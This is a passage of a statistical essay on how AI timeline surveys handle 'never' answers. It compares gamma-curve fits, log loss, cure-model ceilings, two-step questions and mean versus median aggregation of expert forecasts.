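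For HLMI, 875 people answered the fixed-probabilities version, so each "never" adds about 114,000 years. For FAOL, the two versions received 774 answers in total. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the participants given this question got each version, so about 387 people answered each, and each "never" adds about 258,000 years.

| Question | Mean answer in years | Implied number of "never" answers | Share of respondents |
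|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 1,310 | 0 | 0% |
| HLMI, 90% chance | 457,000 | 4.0 | 0.5% |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 508,000 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 784,000 | 3.0 | 0.8% |
| FAOL, 90% chance | 1,010,000 | 3.9 | 1.0% |

These counts are inferred from averages. A respondent who typed 100 million, or several who typed tens of millions, would have the same effect on the mean as a "never". The exact size of the FAOL group is also uncertain. But all the results are close to whole numbers, as we would expect if nearly all of each large mean came from a few stand-ins of exactly 100 million years. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers on the Open Science Framework, an online research archive, so a direct count could confirm or correct the estimate.

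### Why changing the stand-in made little difference

Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the value they substituted for "never". They don't say which other values they tried or how much the results changed, but the claim is easy to believe given the estimated counts.

The headline ESPAI forecast averages individual probabilities, each between 0% and 100%, so one person among *n* can change the result by at most 1/*n*. In an average of years, by contrast, a single "never" can add hundreds of thousands of years. If four of the 1,714 people in the combined HLMI forecast typed "never", the choice of stand-in date could move the group's probability for any year by at most about 0.2 percentage points. For FAOL, with four people out of 774, the limit is about 0.5 points. Switching from one very late stand-in to another should have an even smaller effect, although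 that also depends on how the stand-in changes each person's fitted curve.

The claim covers only how late the stand-in date is. Any finite date, however late, still implies that the event will happen one day. The result also depends on how rare typed "never" answers were in 2023. If 16.5% of respondents had answered "never", as they did for the 90% question in the Müller and Bostrom poll, the limit would be 16.5 percentage points instead of less than one.

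### Typing "never" and ticking a box

Respondents chose "never" far more often when the form offered it as a box:

| Probability | "Never" box, Müller and Bostrom (HLMI) | Typed "never", ESPAI 2023 (HLMI) | Typed "never", ESPAI 2023 (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0% | about 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 0% | about 0.8% |
| 90% | 16.5% | about 0.5% | about 1.0% |

At the rate in the last row of the first column, about 144 of the 875 people who answered the ESPAI question on HLMI would have said "never" at 90%, but an estimated four did.

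The number of "never" answers also grows differently in the two surveys as the probability rises from 10% to 90%. In the Müller and Bostrom poll, 14 times as many people answered "never" at 90% as at 10%, so most of the "never" answers at 90% came from people with some doubt about HLMI rather than from people who ruled it out. For FAOL in ESPAI, the number only doubles, from about two respondents to about four. If those respondents were consistent, about half of the people who typed "never" at 90% also typed it at 10%, which means they saw at least a 90% chance that FAOL would never come. Perhaps only firm sceptics type "never" into a field meant for a number, while people with milder doubts enter a large number or leave the field empty. But these counts are so small that one or two different answers would change the pattern.

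The form may not explain the whole gap, since the surveys also differed in their respondents, dates and definitions of HLMI. ESPAI's stricter definition should have produced more "never" answers, which makes the gap harder to explain. Differences between the respondents, or in what they had seen AI do by 2023, could have produced fewer.

All three AI@50 questions offered "never" as an option in the same form to the same conference audience. The share of voters who chose it ranged from 14% to 41%, depending on what the question was about.

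Researchers could measure the box's effect directly by adding it to the form for a random half of the people who get the fixed-probabilities questions. Both halves would come from the same population in the same year and see the same definition of HLMI, so a large enough difference in the share of "never" answers would have to come from the form.

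## Fitting a gamma curve to each respondent

After converting every "never" to a number, the analyst fits a full cumulative curve to each respondent's three points. ESPAI has always used a gamma curve, which assigns no probability to the event never happening.

### Why three points are not enough

ESPAI needs full curves, rather than just the raw answers, to combine its two versions of the question and to compare its surveys over time. As Adamczewski notes, the fixed-years question counts from the day of the survey, so "in 10 years" meant 2032 to respondents in 2022 and 2033 to respondents in 2023.

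Full curves also produce dates that respondents never gave. In the 2023 answers about FAOL, the median probabilities were 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. Most people asked about these horizons therefore expected the 50% date to fall beyond the last one. The gamma curve that best fits the three medians crosses 50% after about 150 years, three times the last horizon.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason for fitting a full curve, which is that scoring a forecast at a single date can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a high probability of happening by July 7, and it happens on July 14. Judged only at July 7, the forecast was bad, although it missed by just a week. A full curve avoids this problem because it gives a probability for every date.

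The drawback is that the fitted curve specifies more than the respondent said. Respondents gave only three numbers and never saw the curve analysts later fitted, so they couldn't object to it.

### The gamma formula

A gamma curve has two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, both greater than zero. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *u*^(*k* − 1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*

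Γ(*k*) is the same integral with *u* running from 0 to infinity.

Doubling the scale makes every date on the curve twice as far away. The shape controls how the probability is spread around the middle. With a shape of 1, the formula reduces to 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), which describes an event that has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. That yearly chance falls over time if the shape is below 1, and rises from zero if it is above 1. When the shape is a whole number, the curve also describes the time needed to complete that many steps in a row, each with a constant yearly chance of completion and an average wait of *θ* years. The mean date is *k* × *θ* years away.

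All four curves below reach 50% after 50 years:

| Shape | Scale | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 220 years | 2 | 50 | 297 |
| 1 | 72 years | 8 | 50 | 166 |
| 3 | 19 years | 21 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 years | 32 | 50 | 73 |

Once the 50% date is fixed, the 10% date determines the 90% date. This is a strong assumption about respondents, who could give any 90% date or none.

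### Least squares

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers by least squares, and averaged the resulting curves. The AI Impacts analysis of the 2022 survey and the Grace and colleagues article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys also start from a gamma curve for each person. If the three points are (*t*₁, *p*₁), (*t*₂, *p*₂) and (*t*₃, *p*₃), least squares picks the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

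(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

The formula is the same for both versions of the question because both produce pairs of years and probabilities. No equation directly gives the values that minimize the sum, so a computer tries different values until the sum stops falling. Zhang and colleagues, who also used gamma curves, did this with a standard search function in the statistics program R.

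A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. The mismatch is small for the respondent from the first section, who answered 5, 25 and 95 years. The gamma curve through the first two answers reaches 95% by year 95, where the respondent said 90%. Least squares spreads this error over the three points, and the result is acceptable.

Grace and colleagues put a 95% confidence band around the group's average curve by randomly resampling the respondents 10,000 times. The band shows how much the average might differ with other respondents. It doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of gamma curves, because every sample uses them.

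### Why a gamma curve has no never mass

As *t* grows, the integral in the formula approaches Γ(*k*), so the integral divided by Γ(*k*) approaches 1. Every gamma curve therefore has a ceiling of 100% and a never mass of zero, whatever its shape and scale. The curve never reaches 100%, but it passes 90%, 99% and 99.9% after a finite number of years.

A gamma curve can't level off below 100% because the yearly chance of the event settles close to 1/*θ* far in the future instead of falling toward zero. With a scale of 20 years, if HLMI hasn't arrived after centuries, it still has a nearly 5% chance of arriving in the next year. A person who suspects that HLMI is impossible would instead take centuries of failure as evidence that it isn't coming.

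Zhang and colleagues concede that the 100% ceiling is wrong for some respondents, and they think it partly explains why their 2019 group curve rises so steeply. Their preferred curve, which takes the median of everyone's shapes and scales, was steeper than one made by smoothing the raw answers without assuming any formula. This fits their explanation, because the smoothed curve doesn't have to reach 100%. But the preferred curve was also steeper than the average of the individual gamma curves, and the gamma assumption can't explain that difference, since both start from the same fits. The two gamma methods gave very close 50% dates, so the steepness matters mainly for early and late dates. Zhang and colleagues advise readers to keep this steepness in mind when interpreting the far end of the curve.

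### "Never" at 90% only

A respondent might expect a 10% chance of HLMI in 20 years and a 50% chance in 50 years, and answer "never" at 90%. The 2023 stand-in replaces that "never" with 100 million years.

A gamma curve with a shape of 2.84 and a scale of 19.85 years passes through the first two points. It is at 100% by year 100 million, but the respondent answered 90%, so it misses the third point by 0.1 and the sum of squares is 0.01. No other gamma curve does better. A curve still near 90% after 100 million years would have to be almost flat between years 20 and 50, so it would miss the first two answers by much more.

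The fitted curve reaches 90% after about 101 years and 99% after about 162, although the respondent said the chance would never reach 90%.

The "never" has no effect on the fit. The curve would be the same if the analyst deleted that answer, or if the respondent had answered 20, 50 and 101 years. Since this person's ceiling is somewhere between 50% and 90%, the fitted curve eventually ends up 10 to 50 percentage points too high. At year 50, the curve matches the respondent's answer, so the error doesn't show there.

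The curve already reaches 99.997% after 300 years, so any later stand-in for "never" gives practically the same fit. This explains much of why Grace and colleagues reported that their 2023 analysis was insensitive to the value they used. If the few people who typed "never" for HLMI, apparently all at the 90% question, gave ordinary dates for 10% and 50%, their curves would have been practically the same with a stand-in of 1,000 years or a billion.

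### "Never" at 50% and 90%

A firmer sceptic sees a 10% chance in 100 years and answers "never" to the other two questions. Both of those answers now have the same date, so the analyst is asking for a curve that stands at 50% and at 90% in the same year. The best compromise is halfway, at 70%. Least squares therefore looks for a gamma curve that passes through 10% at year 100 and 70% at the stand-in, and there is exactly one for each stand-in:

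| Stand-in | Shape | Scale | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 50 years | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1.08 | 765 years | 0.9% | 4.9% | 590 years away |
| 10,000 years | 0.45 | 21,000 years | 3.5% | 7.3% | 4,000 years away |
| 100,000,000 years | 0.14 | 1.9 billion years | 7.2% | 9.1% | 9 million years away |

This time the stand-in changes the whole curve. A later stand-in moves the 50% date later, as expected, but it also raises the early probabilities. With a stand-in of 100 million years, the fitted curve gives HLMI a 7% chance within 10 years and a 5% chance within one year. The respondent gave only a 10% chance for the next century, and more than half of that now falls in the first year. A curve that takes 100 million years to climb from 10% to 70% needs a shape parameter far below 1, which makes it rise steeply at the start. An analyst who chooses a later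 stand-in to reflect the respondent's scepticism therefore increases the near-term probability of HLMI.

The table also assumes that the computer finds the best curve, which it may not. Any ordinary gamma curve that passes through 10% at year 100 and reaches 100% long before the stand-in misses the other two answers by 0.5 and 0.1, so its squared errors sum to 0.26. The best curve has a sum of 0.08, but its shape and scale are very different, and small changes to an ordinary curve's shape and scale don't reduce the sum. A search that starts among ordinary curves can easily stop at one of them. It might return a curve with a 50% date 190 years away or one with a 50% date 320 years away, since both have the same error.

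### Three times "never" and three times 0%

If someone answers "never" to all three questions, the points to fit are 10%, 50% and 90%, all in year 100 million. The best-fitting gamma curves are those that pass through 50% in that year, and there are infinitely many of them. A curve with a shape of 1 gives HLMI practically no chance in the next 50 years, which is what the respondent meant, but one with a shape of 0.1 fits the answers equally well and gives it a 12% chance. Here too, the search may stop early and return a curve close to the one it started from. An analyst should check these fits individually, or skip the fitting and enter a flat line at 0%.

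Few people are affected. If the people who typed "never" about FAOL in 2023 were consistent, about two of the 774 respondents typed it three times and one typed it twice.

Answers of 0% at all three horizons are far more common. No gamma curve fits them perfectly, because every gamma curve is above zero from the start, but many come so close that the error disappears in rounding. A curve with a shape of 100 and a scale of one year gives a probability of less than one in a million at year 50 and reaches 50% around year 100. With a scale of 100 years, the 50% date moves to about year 10,000. Both curves fit the three zeros almost perfectly. The respondent gave no information about what happens after year 50, so the 50% date depends on which curve the fitting search finds.

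For FAOL in 2023, 15% or more of the fixed-years group gave three zeros. That is roughly 58 people, or 7.5% of everyone who answered either version. The 2023 headline for FAOL is a 50% chance by 2116, which is 93 years after the survey and well past the last horizon. Depending on where the software placed those 58 curves, the average probability for 2116 across both versions could differ by up to 7.5 percentage points. The real effect is probably smaller, but the upper limit for typed "never" answers to the same question was only about 0.5 points.

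### Tests of the fitting method

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and faulted the usual fits because a gamma curve can't match every set of three points. He also points out that earlier analyses gave no reason for choosing the gamma family, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family.

The other fault comes from least squares. The gamma curve typically comes acceptably close to all three answers, but in the bad cases it matches two and misses the third by a wide margin. The missed answer is always the 10% or the 90% one. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, where the fitted curve was at 99.98%. The gap is only 10 percentage points, but the curve's odds were 777 times higher than the respondent's odds of 9 to 1. By Adamczewski's informal count, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor in this way.

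Least squares allows this because it treats a gap of 5 points near 99% the same as a gap of 5 points near 50%. Adamczewski recommends *log loss* instead, which penalizes a curve heavily for near-certainty that the respondent didn't express:

log loss = −Σ [*p* log *F*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *F*(*t*))]

The sum runs over the three answers. When he refitted the gamma curves with log loss, the extreme misses in his examples disappeared.

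He also tried the Weibull curve, which has two parameters like the gamma, and the generalised gamma, which has three. As far as he could tell, the generalised gamma still can't pass through every set of three points. His own "flexible" curves can, because they interpolate between the answers. Their exact mathematics is proprietary, although he published the fitted curves. The code, *espai* by tadamcz, lets others repeat the comparison with any of these families.

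None of the changes moved the aggregate forecast much. Switching to log loss had almost no effect, and using flexible curves had only slightly more. Adamczewski suggests that most of the original fits were good enough, but writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

### Whether the tests cover "never"

These results are reassuring about ordinary answers but provide little evidence about "never", because so few people in the 2023 data typed it. "Never" made up at most about 1% of the answers to any of the HLMI and FAOL questions, and the poor fits that Adamczewski plots come from roughly the 50th to the 95th percentile of badness. To see what the alternatives would do to a "never" answer, we can return to the respondent who said 20 years, 50 years and "never".

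The curve that least squares chose is unacceptable under log loss. The respondent's third point leaves a 10% chance that HLMI has not arrived by year 100 million, while the curve leaves almost none, so log(1 − *F*(*t*)) is a huge negative number. The exact loss is about 500,000, but a computer rounds *F*(*t*) to 1 and returns an infinite loss. The software must either cap the penalty, which is another choice for the analyst, or find a gamma curve that is still clearly below 100% after 100 million years.

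Such curves exist, but they fit the other two answers badly:

| Method | Stand-in | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 50 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own answers | none | 10% | 50% | 50 years away |
| Least squares | 1,000 or 100,000,000 years | 10% | 50% | 50 years away |
| Log loss | 1,000 years | about 22% | about 33% | about 140 years away |
| Log loss | 100,000,000 years | about 29% | about 31% | about 33,000 years away |

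Least squares fits the two dates and ignores the "never". Log loss lets the "never" affect the fit, but the resulting curve no longer matches the dates and depends heavily on the stand-in. With a stand-in of 100 million years, the log-loss curve also gives HLMI a 23% chance within a single year, which nothing in the answers supports. For this respondent, least squares is better up to year 50, although it is the cruder method, and both are poor after that. The problem is that no gamma curve can rise to 50% in 50 years and then stay below 90%.

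A flexible curve would pass through all three points and stay below 90% for 100 million years, so it is consistent with the "never" for every date of practical interest. But its path after year 50 still depends on the stand-in. If we use a simpler rule than Adamczewski's and connect the last two points with a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, the chance by year 100 is 52% with a stand-in of 100 million years and 59% with a stand-in of 1,000. Even a flexible curve needs an extra rule for the sceptic who says "never" at both 50% and 90%, because no smooth curve can have two values in the same year.

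In the 2023 data, even completely different curves for these people would have moved the group's average by less than one percentage point. The effect could be larger in a survey with a "never" box. Suppose that 16.5% of respondents, the share who ticked "never" for 90% probability in the Müller and Bostrom poll, all answered 20 years, 50 years and "never". With 100 million years standing in for "never", switching from least squares to log loss would raise the group's average probability by about 3 points at year 20, but lower it by about 3 points at year 50 and about 11 points at year 160.

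## Curves that leave room for "never"

A gamma curve always rises to 100%. The simplest way to remove this assumption is to multiply an ordinary curve by the respondent's ceiling:

*F*(*t*) = *c* × *G*(*t*)

Here *c* is the ceiling, or the probability that the event ever happens, and *G*(*t*) is the probability that it happens by time *t* if it ever does. *G* can be a gamma curve or any other cumulative curve that rises to 100%. *F* levels off at *c*, and the remaining 1 − *c* is the never mass. When *c* is 100%, the formula gives the standard ESPAI fit.

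A ceiling also changes what a long wait implies. If the event hasn't happened by year *t*, the probability that it never will is

(1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* × *G*(*t*))

Suppose a respondent's curve has a ceiling of 70%, meaning a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives, and gives a 50% chance that it arrives within 50 years. If 50 years pass without HLMI, the probability of "never" should rise from 30% to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. With a gamma curve and no ceiling, that probability would stay at zero however many years passed.

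### Cure models

Medical statisticians have used this formula for decades. After cancer treatment, some patients relapse and others never do, but standard models of time to relapse assume that every patient eventually relapses. *Laplacian-P-splines for Bayesian inference in the mixture cure model* (2021) traces the alternative, the *mixture cure model*, to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952). This model divides patients into those who are cured and those still at risk.

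*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with different letters. The share of patients who have relapsed by time *t* is *p* × *F*₀(*t*), where *p* is the share at risk and *F*₀ is the curve for those patients. Statisticians call *F*₀ a proper distribution because its total probability is 100%, and they call the curve for all patients improper because its total is lower.

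Nobody is immune to death, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues interpret the "cured" share in survival studies as patients whose risk becomes negligible after enough time. Some survey respondents may use "never" in a similarly loose way, to mean a chance too small or too remote to matter.

### "Never" and censoring

A trial usually ends before every patient at risk has relapsed. If a patient leaves after five years without a relapse, statisticians call the observation *censored*, because they don't know whether the patient is cured or will relapse later.

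A "never" answer to the 90% question means that the respondent's probability ceiling is below 90%. An analyst who treated the answer as an observation censored in 2100 would keep only "later than 2100" and lose the ceiling. A respondent who answers "never" to all three questions is closer to a patient known to be cured. *A Generalized Mixture Cure Model Incorporating Known Cured Individuals* (2024) covers such patients.

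The fixed-years question produces something like censoring, because the probability left over after the last horizon covers both later arrival and no arrival. In medicine, researchers can separate the two by running a longer trial. In a survey, they can ask respondents about later years, since waiting won't show what respondents believed about those years.

### What a single "never" leaves open

The respondent from the previous section expects a 10% chance of HLMI in 20 years and a 50% chance in 50 years, and answers "never" at 90%. Their ceiling is at least 50% and below 90%. To see how much this leaves open, we can use a Weibull curve for *G*, which has a simpler formula than the gamma:

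*G*(*t*) = 1 − *e*^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

For any ceiling above 50%, there is a scale *λ* and a shape *k* that make *F* pass exactly through both dates. Here are three examples:

| Ceiling | Chance by year 20 | Chance by year 50 | Chance by year 100 | Median wait if HLMI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 50% | 55% | 32 years |
| 70% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 39 years |
| 85% | 10% | 50% | 83% | 45 years |

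The three curves all fit the respondent's answers. They stay within about four percentage points of each other until year 50 and then diverge. Without a further assumption, an analyst can say only that the chance by year 100 is between 50% and 90%.

The last column shows that the conditional forecast also depends on the ceiling. The median wait assuming arrival is the time at which *F* reaches half its ceiling, so it ranges from 32 to 45 years even though the respondent's answers are the same in each row.

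### Low ceilings and slow curves

Fixed-years answers leave even more open. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 17% chance within 10 years, 29% within 20 and 50% within 50. One curve that fits these answers rises slowly to 100%:

*F*(*t*) = *t* / (*t* + 50)

Another is a Weibull curve with a ceiling of 70%:

*F*(*t*) = 0.7 × (1 − *e*^(−(*t*/39.4)^0.95))

| Years from now | Slow curve | Curve with a 70% ceiling |
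|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 29% | 29% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 67% | 64% |
| 200 | 80% | 69% |
| 500 | 91% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 70% |

The slow curve puts no probability on "never" and reaches 90% after 450 years. The other curve puts 30% on "never", so it never reaches 90%. The three answers aren't enough to tell which curve is closer to the respondent's view. A fourth answer for year 100 would hardly help, because the curves are only three percentage points apart there.

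If the software estimates the ceiling along with the shape and scale, the result is extremely sensitive to rounding. With three unknowns and three answers, the curve will often fit perfectly, which makes the ceiling look more precise than it is. If a respondent rounds the answers to 15%, 30% and 50%, the best-fitting Weibull curve has a ceiling of about 53%, which leaves about 47% for "never". If the first answer is rounded to 20% instead, the best-fitting ceiling is 100%, which leaves nothing for "never".

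Cure models have the same problem when a trial is too short. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that, for common families such as the gamma and Weibull, a complete curve would determine the cured share, but real data do so only if follow-up lasts until all the patients at risk would have relapsed. They cite a study that analysed each of six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date and found that estimates of average survival could rise or fall substantially. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging by eye whether a curve has levelled off can lead to overestimating the cured share. The equivalent mistake in a timeline survey is to overestimate the never mass.

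Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a test that gives a sense of how short the survey horizons are. It takes the share of at-risk patients who have not relapsed by the end of follow-up and divides it by the same share among all patients. The result should be below 5%. For the curve with the 70% ceiling, the two shares at year 50 are 28.5% and 50%, which gives 57%. The result doesn't drop below 5% until about year 177.

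Statisticians can sometimes make up for short follow-up with an assumption about late events. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), for example, assumes that the patients at risk have a heavy-tailed curve, meaning that very late relapses remain fairly likely. An analyst of survey answers could make a similar assumption, but the estimated ceiling would then depend mostly on it.

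### Limits on a group's never mass

The number of "never" answers limits the average probability a group can give to "never", without fitting a curve. In the Müller and Bostrom poll, 2 people answered "never" at the 10% probability level, 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%. The calculation below assumes that all 170 respondents answered each question and that anyone who said "never" at one level also said it at the higher ones.

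| Answers | People | Lowest never mass | Highest never mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates at all three | 142 | 0% | 10% |
| "Never" at 90% only | 21 | 10% | 50% |
| "Never" at 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| "Never" at all three | 2 | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 170 | 3.8% | 18.4% |

The average probability assigned to "never" is therefore between about 4% and 18%. If we average everybody's curves, the group curve levels off between about 82% and 96%.

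The same limits can be calculated for any survey that asks for 10%, 50% and 90% dates. If *q*₁₀, *q*₅₀ and *q*₉₀ are the shares of people who answer "never" at each probability, then

lowest average = 0.4*q*₁₀ + 0.4*q*₅₀ + 0.1*q*₉₀

highest average = 0.1 + 0.1*q*₁₀ + 0.4*q*₅₀ + 0.4*q*₉₀

Because the second formula starts with 0.1, the upper limit is at least 10% even if nobody answers "never". For HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI, an estimated four of 875 people typed "never", all at the 90% level, which puts the average probability of "never" between 0.05% and 10.2%.

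In the Müller and Bostrom poll, the 142 people who gave three dates account for 8.4 of the 14.6 percentage points between the limits, because each of them could assign "never" a probability anywhere from zero to 10%. A follow-up question only for people who answered "never" would not reduce this part of the uncertainty.

### Asking in two steps

A better solution is to ask everyone for the probability that the event will ever happen, and then for its date if it does. The first answer is *c* and the second gives *G*. Nobody needs to type "never" in the second step, because it assumes the event happens and so every respondent's curve reaches 100%. A gamma curve therefore has the right ceiling for *G*, although it may still have the wrong shape.

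Some recent surveys have used parts of this method. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants first gave the probability that digital minds are possible in principle. The next question was "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?" The median answer was 73% and the mean was 70.7%. Participants then gave the probability that digital minds would exist by each of five years.

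These dates were not conditional on digital minds ever being created, but dividing the mean for each year by 70.7% gives an approximate conditional forecast for the group:

| Year | Mean probability by then | Assuming digital minds are ever created |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.3% | 12% |
| 2030 | 25.5% | 36% |
| 2040 | 39.8% | 56% |
| 2050 | 48.8% | 69% |
| 2100 | 62.6% | 89% |
| Ever | 70.7% | 100% |

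If we draw straight lines between these points, the mean probability reaches 50% around 2054 and the conditional forecast reaches it around 2037, so the survey could support two headline dates 17 years apart.

Answers to the question about possibility also help explain the never mass of 29.3%. Participants gave a mean probability of 86.4% that digital minds are possible in principle, so doubts about possibility account for about 14 points. The other 16 or so come from doubts that people will create digital minds even if they are possible. In written comments on the timing question, the barrier participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening first.

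In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the mean probability that AI systems with subjective experience will never exist was 28.7% among AI researchers and 37.1% among the public. These answers imply average ceilings of about 71% and 63%. But Dreksler and colleagues did not use these answers when fitting curves to the dates. They replaced the gamma curve with a sequence of more flexible families, all of which still rise to 100%. As a result, the average fitted curve eventually passes the average ceiling:

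| Group | Average ceiling from the "never" question | Average fitted curve in 2100 | Average fitted curve in 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 71% | 71% | 83% |
| US public | 63% | 71% | 80% |

The public's curve passes 63% in the early 2070s. The comparison isn't exact, because Dreksler and colleagues' fitted curves exclude answers of the year 9999 or later, as well as 109 people whose answers didn't match any of the curve families closely enough.

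These exclusions probably removed some sceptics. Among researchers who got the fixed-years question, the mean answer for 2100 was 61.1%, but the mean of the fitted curves was 65.9%. For the public, the figures were 57.6% and 64.0%. Most of the increase must come from the exclusions, since the accepted curves had to pass very close to each respondent's answers.

Of the three questions, only the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about AGI asks for a conditional date. Its first step covers only the period before 2100, so the experts' median of 80% is a lower limit on the curve's ceiling, which is the probability that AGI ever arrives.

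### Objections to the two-step question

The extra question seems to put off few respondents. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 520 of the 582 researchers gave a probability for "never", while 502 finished the whole survey. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 66 of 67 participants answered the "ever" question. Asking the question throughout ESPAI would burden respondents more, because that survey covers many individual tasks and occupations, but researchers could limit it to HLMI and FAOL.

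A more serious objection is that people may not have reliable views about unlimited time. Nobody can build a track record on such questions, because no amount of waiting can prove that an event will never happen. People may also base one answer on the other. One participant in the digital minds survey described setting the probability for 2100 slightly below the probability for "ever". If many people did this, the small gap between the two answers is weak evidence of what they expect after 2100.

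The answers collected so far are at least consistent on average. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the mean probability of arrival by 2100 and the mean probability of "never" add up to 90% for researchers and 95% for the public. Both totals are below 100%, which leaves room for arrival after 2100. Careless answers to the two questions could have pushed the totals above 100%.

Even a rough direct answer about the probability of "never" can be much better than none. If someone says "never" only at 90%, that probability could lie anywhere in a range of 40 percentage points, so an answer that is off by 10 points would still narrow it considerably.

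Researchers who want a forecast they can eventually check could ask about a distant year instead of "ever". The Forecasting Research Institute's limit of 2100 allows this, but a later limit, such as 2500, would better separate late arrival from "never".

Wording is harder to deal with, because small changes in the description of the event can change the probability assigned to "never". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when AI could do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. They counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and some participants confirmed in comments that they meant this. Of 164 people, 15 gave such an answer for AI that can do 99% of these tasks, and five did for AI that can do 50%.

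Estimates also depend on how mental abilities are defined. AI researchers gave a mean probability of 61% that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2100, but 41% for AI systems that can experience pain and suffering. The first question's definition of subjective experience already mentioned pain, so the lower figure may partly reflect the second question's emphasis on suffering.

A question can also measure something other than the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question is about agreement among its panelists, so a panelist who expects AGI to arrive but expects the panel to stay divided should give a low probability. In an earlier question from the same project, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"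 survey* (2025), a forum post, points out that the institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

The HLMI question should specify whether "never" includes cases where a catastrophe stops AI research. ESPAI's existing instruction to assume no major disruption would exclude those cases, while the "ever" question about digital minds had no such instruction. Researchers could also ask half the respondents for the chance that HLMI will ever exist and the other half for the chance that it never will. If respondents treat the two versions as equivalent, the average answers should add up to about 100%.

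## Combining individual curves into one forecast

Once each respondent has a curve, the analyst has to combine several hundred of them into one. Adamczewski sorts the methods into vertical ones, where the analyst picks a year and combines everyone's probabilities for that year, and horizontal ones, where the analyst picks a probability and combines the dates at which everyone's curves reach it. With either kind, the analyst can use a mean, a median or something more elaborate, and the choice largely determines how a minority who answer "never" affect the combined forecast.

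Suppose one of five respondents is sure that HLMI will never arrive. The other four are sure that it will arrive some day, and they put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%.

| | By 2100 | In the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Individual probabilities | 0, 60, 80, 90, 100% | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100% |
| Mean of probabilities | 66% | 80% |
| Median of probabilities | 80% | 100% |
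| Mean without the highest and lowest | 77% | 100% |
| Mean of dates | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | undefined | undefined |

### Means and medians of probabilities

The mean of probabilities is the rule behind the published ESPAI forecasts. For *n* respondents, the group's curve is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The ceiling of this curve is the average of the individual ceilings. The sceptic's ceiling is zero and the other four respondents' are 100%, so the group's curve levels off at 80%. The remaining 20% reflects the sceptic's "never" answer, and it is permanent if the individual curves can level off below 100%. The gamma curves used in ESPAI always rise towards 100%, so the gap eventually closes.

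Under median aggregation, the sceptic's 0% in 2100 counts only as one of the two answers below the middle, so an answer of 79% would have given the same median. The median curve levels off at the middle individual ceiling, so it rises to 100% whenever more than half of the individual curves do. If three of the five respondents were certain of "never", the median curve would stay at 0% forever, while the mean would level off at 40%.

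The sceptic still has some effect on the median. The other four forecasts for 2100 have a median of 85% and a mean of 82.5%, so including the sceptic lowers the median by 5 percentage points and the mean by 16.5. For dates in the far future, the sceptic no longer affects the median but lowers the mean by 20 points.

If a share *q* of the group is certain of "never", the mean curve reaches 50% when the average probability among everyone else reaches 0.5/(1 − *q*), the same rule that applies to dated answers. With one sceptic in five, this threshold is 62.5%. If half the group is certain of "never", the curve reaches 50% only if everyone else is certain of arrival, and with a larger share it cannot reach 50%.

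The median curve also depends on how the probability of "never" is spread across respondents. If each of the five respondents gave "never" a 20% chance, the average probability of "never" would be the same as before, so the mean curve would again level off at 80%. The median curve would level off at 80% too, instead of rising to 100%.

Surveys that asked directly about "never" show how far apart the two ceilings can be. The figures below come from the answers to Caviola and Saad's "ever" question and Dreksler and colleagues' "never" question:

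| Group and event | Ceiling of the mean curve | Ceiling of the median curve |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds survey, digital minds | 71% | 73% |
| AI researchers, AI with subjective experience | 71% | 90% |
| US public, AI with subjective experience | 63% | 75% |

The first two groups have the same average ceiling, but much of the doubt among the AI researchers comes from a minority, so the median reflects little of it.

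### Means of dates and of odds

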